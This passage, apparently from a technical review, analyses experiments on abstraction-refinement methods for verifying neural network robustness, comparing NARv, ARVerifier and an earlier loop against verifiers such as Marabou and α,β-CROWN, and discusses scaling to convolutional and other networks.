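| Network | δ | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.02 | 25; 60 | 25; 100 | 25; 366 | 25; 119 |
| Digits | 0.03 | 22; 7,085 | 25; 972 | 25; 1,182 | 25; 260 |
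| Digits | 0.04 | 15; 17,063 | 25; 2,458 | 25; 1,143 | 25; 454 |
| Digits | 0.05 | 7; 28,465 | 20; 8,057 | 25; 1,276 | 25; 586 |
| Photographs | 0.001 | 12; 8,824 | 12; 1,582 | 1; 34,642 | 8; 12,682 |
| Photographs | 0.002 | 4; 28,516 | 8; 12,545 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 19,097 |
| Photographs | 0.003 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 15,242 | 0; 36,000 | 3; 15,250 |
| Photographs | 0.004 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 15,201 | 0; 36,000 | 3; 21,187 |

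NARv helped in every row except the easiest one for Marabou, where it took 65% longer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not save time on very easy queries.

The averages include each unsolved query at the full ten hours, so they don't show how uneven the gains were. On the photograph network with δ = 0.003, NARv with Marabou left five queries unsolved, and these account for 15,000 seconds of the 15,242-second average. The seven solved queries took only about seven minutes each on average, although Marabou alone solved none of them in ten hours.

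Two averages for NARv with Planet are too low for this way of counting. With nine of 12 queries unsolved, each average should be at least 27,000 seconds, but the paper gives 15,250 and 21,187. Either some runs ended early without an answer or the table contains an error.

The choice of verifier sometimes mattered more than the abstraction. On the digit network with δ = 0.05, Planet on its own solved all 25 queries in an average of 1,276 seconds, while NARv with Marabou solved 20 and averaged 8,057 seconds. On the photograph network, NARv with Marabou did better, and Planet on its own solved only one query in 48.

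### The 2020 loop tested again

Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with the 2020 loop on ACAS Xu. They ran 900 robustness queries for each δ, with Marabou as the verifier throughout and a one-hour limit. Each cell gives the number solved, the average time in seconds, and the average number of hidden neurons in the final network.

| δ | NARv | 2020 loop, indicator-guided merging | 2020 loop, full merging |
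|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888; 50; 271 | 892; 629; 860 | 884; 1,373; 828 |
| 0.02 | 881; 88; 210 | 815; 1,185; 882 | 731; 1,980; 824 |
| 0.03 | 893; 105; 212 | 497; 2,331; 887 | 368; 2,836; 784 |
| 0.04 | 886; 169; 229 | 327; 2,742; 884 | 233; 3,035; 684 |

NARv was 13 to 28 times as fast as the 2020 loop, depending on δ and the starting point. The comparison did not include Marabou alone, so it does not show whether NARv is faster on ACAS Xu than verification without abstraction.

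Here indicator-guided merging beat full merging at every δ, the opposite of the 2020 result. The shorter time limit may explain the difference. The loop needs about 800 splits to grow from 24 hidden neurons to 828. With one query per split, a one-hour limit allows about 4.5 seconds per round, including the time to build the network and start Marabou. The 2020 experiment allowed 20 hours and counted only Marabou's time, which left out part of the time each extra round took. The two experiments also checked different properties. Full merging ended with smaller networks on average, but it solved fewer queries, and the ones it failed on may have needed larger networks.

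Neither starting point is better in general. Full merging works well when a very small network is enough to decide the query, but it is slow when the loop has to restore hundreds of neurons one at a time.

### Against faster verifiers

Marabou and Planet rely mainly on exact constraint solving. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with a fast method of calculating linear bounds that can run on a graphics card. Liu and colleagues chose Marabou because they considered it the most efficient of 13 tools in the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) summarise the fifth edition and describe its aims as fair comparison and standard interfaces between tools.

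*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* compares ARVerifier with α,β-CROWN on networks from the competition's benchmarks. The ACAS Xu set has 186 queries: four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. The other queries test robustness for 25 images on each of three digit-recognition networks, which have two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each query had a 30-minute limit. Times are averages in seconds.

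| Network | Hidden neurons | δ | α,β-CROWN: solved; time | ARVerifier with α,β-CROWN: solved; time | Neurons after first merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | – | 186; 7.88 | 186; 9.52 | 267 |
| Digits, 2 layers | 512 | 0.02 | 25; 0.39 | 25; 2.18 | 560 |
| Digits, 2 layers | 512 | 0.05 | 25; 0.31 | 25; 3.26 | 490 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 1,024 | 0.02 | 25; 1.26 | 25; 5.37 | 998 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 1,024 | 0.05 | 19; 497.07 | 21; 421.48 | 987 |
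| Digits, 6 layers | 1,536 | 0.02 | 24; 77.02 | 25; 51.75 | 1,484 |
| Digits, 6 layers | 1,536 | 0.05 | 12; 941.30 | 16; 838.19 | 1,473 |

(The sizes in the last column come from runs with another verifier, Verinet. The first merging takes place before any verifier runs, so they should be much the same here.)

α,β-CROWN was faster on its own in four of the seven rows, up to ten times as fast. ARVerifier helped in the other three, which contain all the queries that α,β-CROWN could not solve in time. It solved seven more queries in total and reduced the total time by 11.61%.

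That percentage depends heavily on the time limit. The averages are consistent with counting each unsolved query as 30 minutes. On that basis, one can separate the time spent on unsolved queries from the time spent on solved ones:

| Verifier | Abstraction | Solved, of 336 | Total time (s) | Time on solved queries (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | none | 316 | 39,399 | 3,399 |
| α,β-CROWN | ARVerifier | 323 | 34,826 | 11,426 |
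| Verinet | none | 302 | 63,279 | 2,079 |
| Verinet | ARVerifier | 315 | 51,445 | 13,645 |
| Verinet | NARv | 306 | 65,152 | 11,152 |
| Verinet | 2020 loop | 301 | 96,826 | 33,826 |
| Marabou | none | 272 | 153,893 | 38,693 |
| Marabou | ARVerifier | 288 | 135,125 | 48,725 |

With all three verifiers, ARVerifier saved time only because fewer queries timed out. The time spent on solved queries rose, partly because the additional ones were hard and partly because abstraction slowed down easy ones. Solving more queries is a gain, but it would be sensible to run the plain verifier first and try abstraction only on the queries it leaves unsolved.

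The older loops did worse when the verifier was fast. With Verinet, the 2020 loop solved one query fewer than Verinet alone and took 53% more time. NARv solved four more but took slightly longer in total, and its average time was lower than Verinet's in only one of the seven rows. The 2020 loop might have done better from a different starting point. Its first network on ACAS Xu averaged 986 neurons, so it evidently did not start from full merging.

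Despite the large gains of 2022, abstraction made a slow verifier faster but not competitive. In tests by Liu and colleagues, NARv with Marabou took 8,057 seconds on average on a two-layer digit network with a δ of 0.05. On a network of the same size and with the same δ, α,β-CROWN solved all 25 queries in 0.31 seconds each. The images and hardware may have differed, but that would hardly explain a factor of 26,000.

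The same holds for ARVerifier's own results, where α,β-CROWN alone solved 316 queries, more than ARVerifier did with Verinet or Marabou, though α,β-CROWN had the help of a graphics card. α,β-CROWN may also have performed below its best, because its settings need manual tuning for networks of different sizes and ARVerifier's developers changed only the time limit from the defaults. They left it out of their comparison with NARv and the 2020 loop because of this need for tuning.

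ARVerifier's abstract networks are also barely smaller than the originals. On the four- and six-layer digit networks, the first merging leaves 96% to 97% as many hidden neurons as in the original, and on one setting of the two-layer network it leaves 9% more than in the original. Most of the merging only reverses the growth caused by preparation. A small reduction could still help if it removes the neurons that force the most case splits, or if merging fixes many neurons as active or inactive. The experiments did not measure either effect, so it is unclear why ARVerifier solved more queries.

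Two of the paper's headline percentages, ARVerifier's improvements of 26.64% over NARv and 46.87% over the 2020 loop, use different baselines. The first divides the time saved by ARVerifier's time, and the second divides it by the 2020 loop's time. Calculated the second way, the improvement over NARv is 21%.

### Which choices the experiments isolate

None of these three sets of experiments varies the closeness measure alone or the culprit strategy alone.

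In their 2020 experiments, Elboher and colleagues varied only the starting point. The comparisons with plain Marabou began with full merging, which needs no closeness measure, so they provide no evidence about that measure. Elboher and colleagues used the same culprit strategy in every run and did not compare it with any other, even a random choice.

NARv differs from the 2020 loop in at least five ways. It sorts neurons into two categories instead of four, can freeze neurons as well as merge them, chooses merges by estimated loss, undoes recorded steps, and keeps refining until the spurious input is gone. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the smaller prepared network. The final network sizes support this, but the experiments do not measure the effect of each change separately.

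The ARVerifier evaluation includes one ablation, an experiment that changes a single component and keeps the rest. It compares inputs from the attack with random inputs, using Verinet on the four- and six-layer digit networks. Most queries took less time with the attack's inputs. ARVerifier uses these inputs both to decide when to stop merging and to calculate how similar two neurons' values are, so the ablation can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't test the similarity formula's other factors or the rule for restoring neurons.

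Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Abstraction Neural Network Generator for Efficient Formal Verification*, also choose merges by distance and report better results than other methods. The reported improvement is for a new merging operator and a new merging algorithm together, so it does not isolate the effect of distance either.

Chau and colleagues' comparison of three culprit strategies, described earlier, used a different kind of abstraction, so it does not fill this gap.

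A fairly simple test could isolate the effect of the culprit strategy. Every run would start from the same fully merged network and use the same verifier, and only the rule for choosing the next split would change. The test would compare the number of splits, the final network size and the total time, with random choice as a baseline. To test closeness measures, a program could use each one to merge the network down to the same number of neurons, then compare how many properties the verifier proves on each merged network before any refinement.

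### How far the loop scales

The six-layer digit network has the most hidden neurons of any network in these experiments, with 1,536 hidden neurons and about 531,000 weights. Preparation can double the number of hidden neurons to 3,072 before merging begins. With α,β-CROWN as the verifier, ARVerifier solved all 25 queries at δ = 0.02 and 16 of 25 at δ = 0.05, compared with 24 and 12 without abstraction. With Marabou, it solved 16 and 5, compared with 14 and 4 without abstraction. The photograph network that Liu and colleagues used has more nodes in total (3,682), but only 600 of them are hidden neurons, and 3,072 are inputs, which the loop does not merge.

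All these networks are fully connected, so each neuron receives values from every neuron in the preceding layer. Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, in which a neuron takes values from only a small patch of the image and many neurons apply the same weights to different patches. Giving the missing connections weight 0 turns such a layer into a fully connected one, and the merging rule then applies unchanged.

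But the result may be very coarse. Suppose two pos-inc neurons each take three pixels as input, with weights 1, −1 and 1, and share no pixels. If every pixel is 1, each neuron outputs 1, and with outgoing weights of 1 they contribute 2 in total. In the fully connected form, each neuron has weight 0 on the other's pixels. Merging takes the larger weight on every edge, so 0 replaces both negative weights and the merged neuron has weights 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. It outputs 4, and with an outgoing weight of 2 it contributes 8 instead of 2.

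Rewriting also discards the regular structure of the layer, and Liu and colleagues leave an abstraction that uses this structure to future work. As evidence that it is feasible, they cite *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* by Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022). The experiments with NARv, ARVerifier and the 2020 loop do not include a convolutional network.

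Other activation functions are untested too. Liu and colleagues expect NARv to handle any function that never falls as its input rises, such as the logistic function or the hyperbolic tangent. The logistic function's outputs are always positive, so the merging rule should work in the later layers as it does for the ReLU. The hyperbolic tangent can output negative values, which would violate the rule's non-negativity condition in every layer after the first. A program could restore the condition by adding 1 to each hyperbolic tangent output and adjusting the next layer's biases to compensate.

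For recurrent networks, which feed values from one time step into the next, Liu and colleagues call the problem open.
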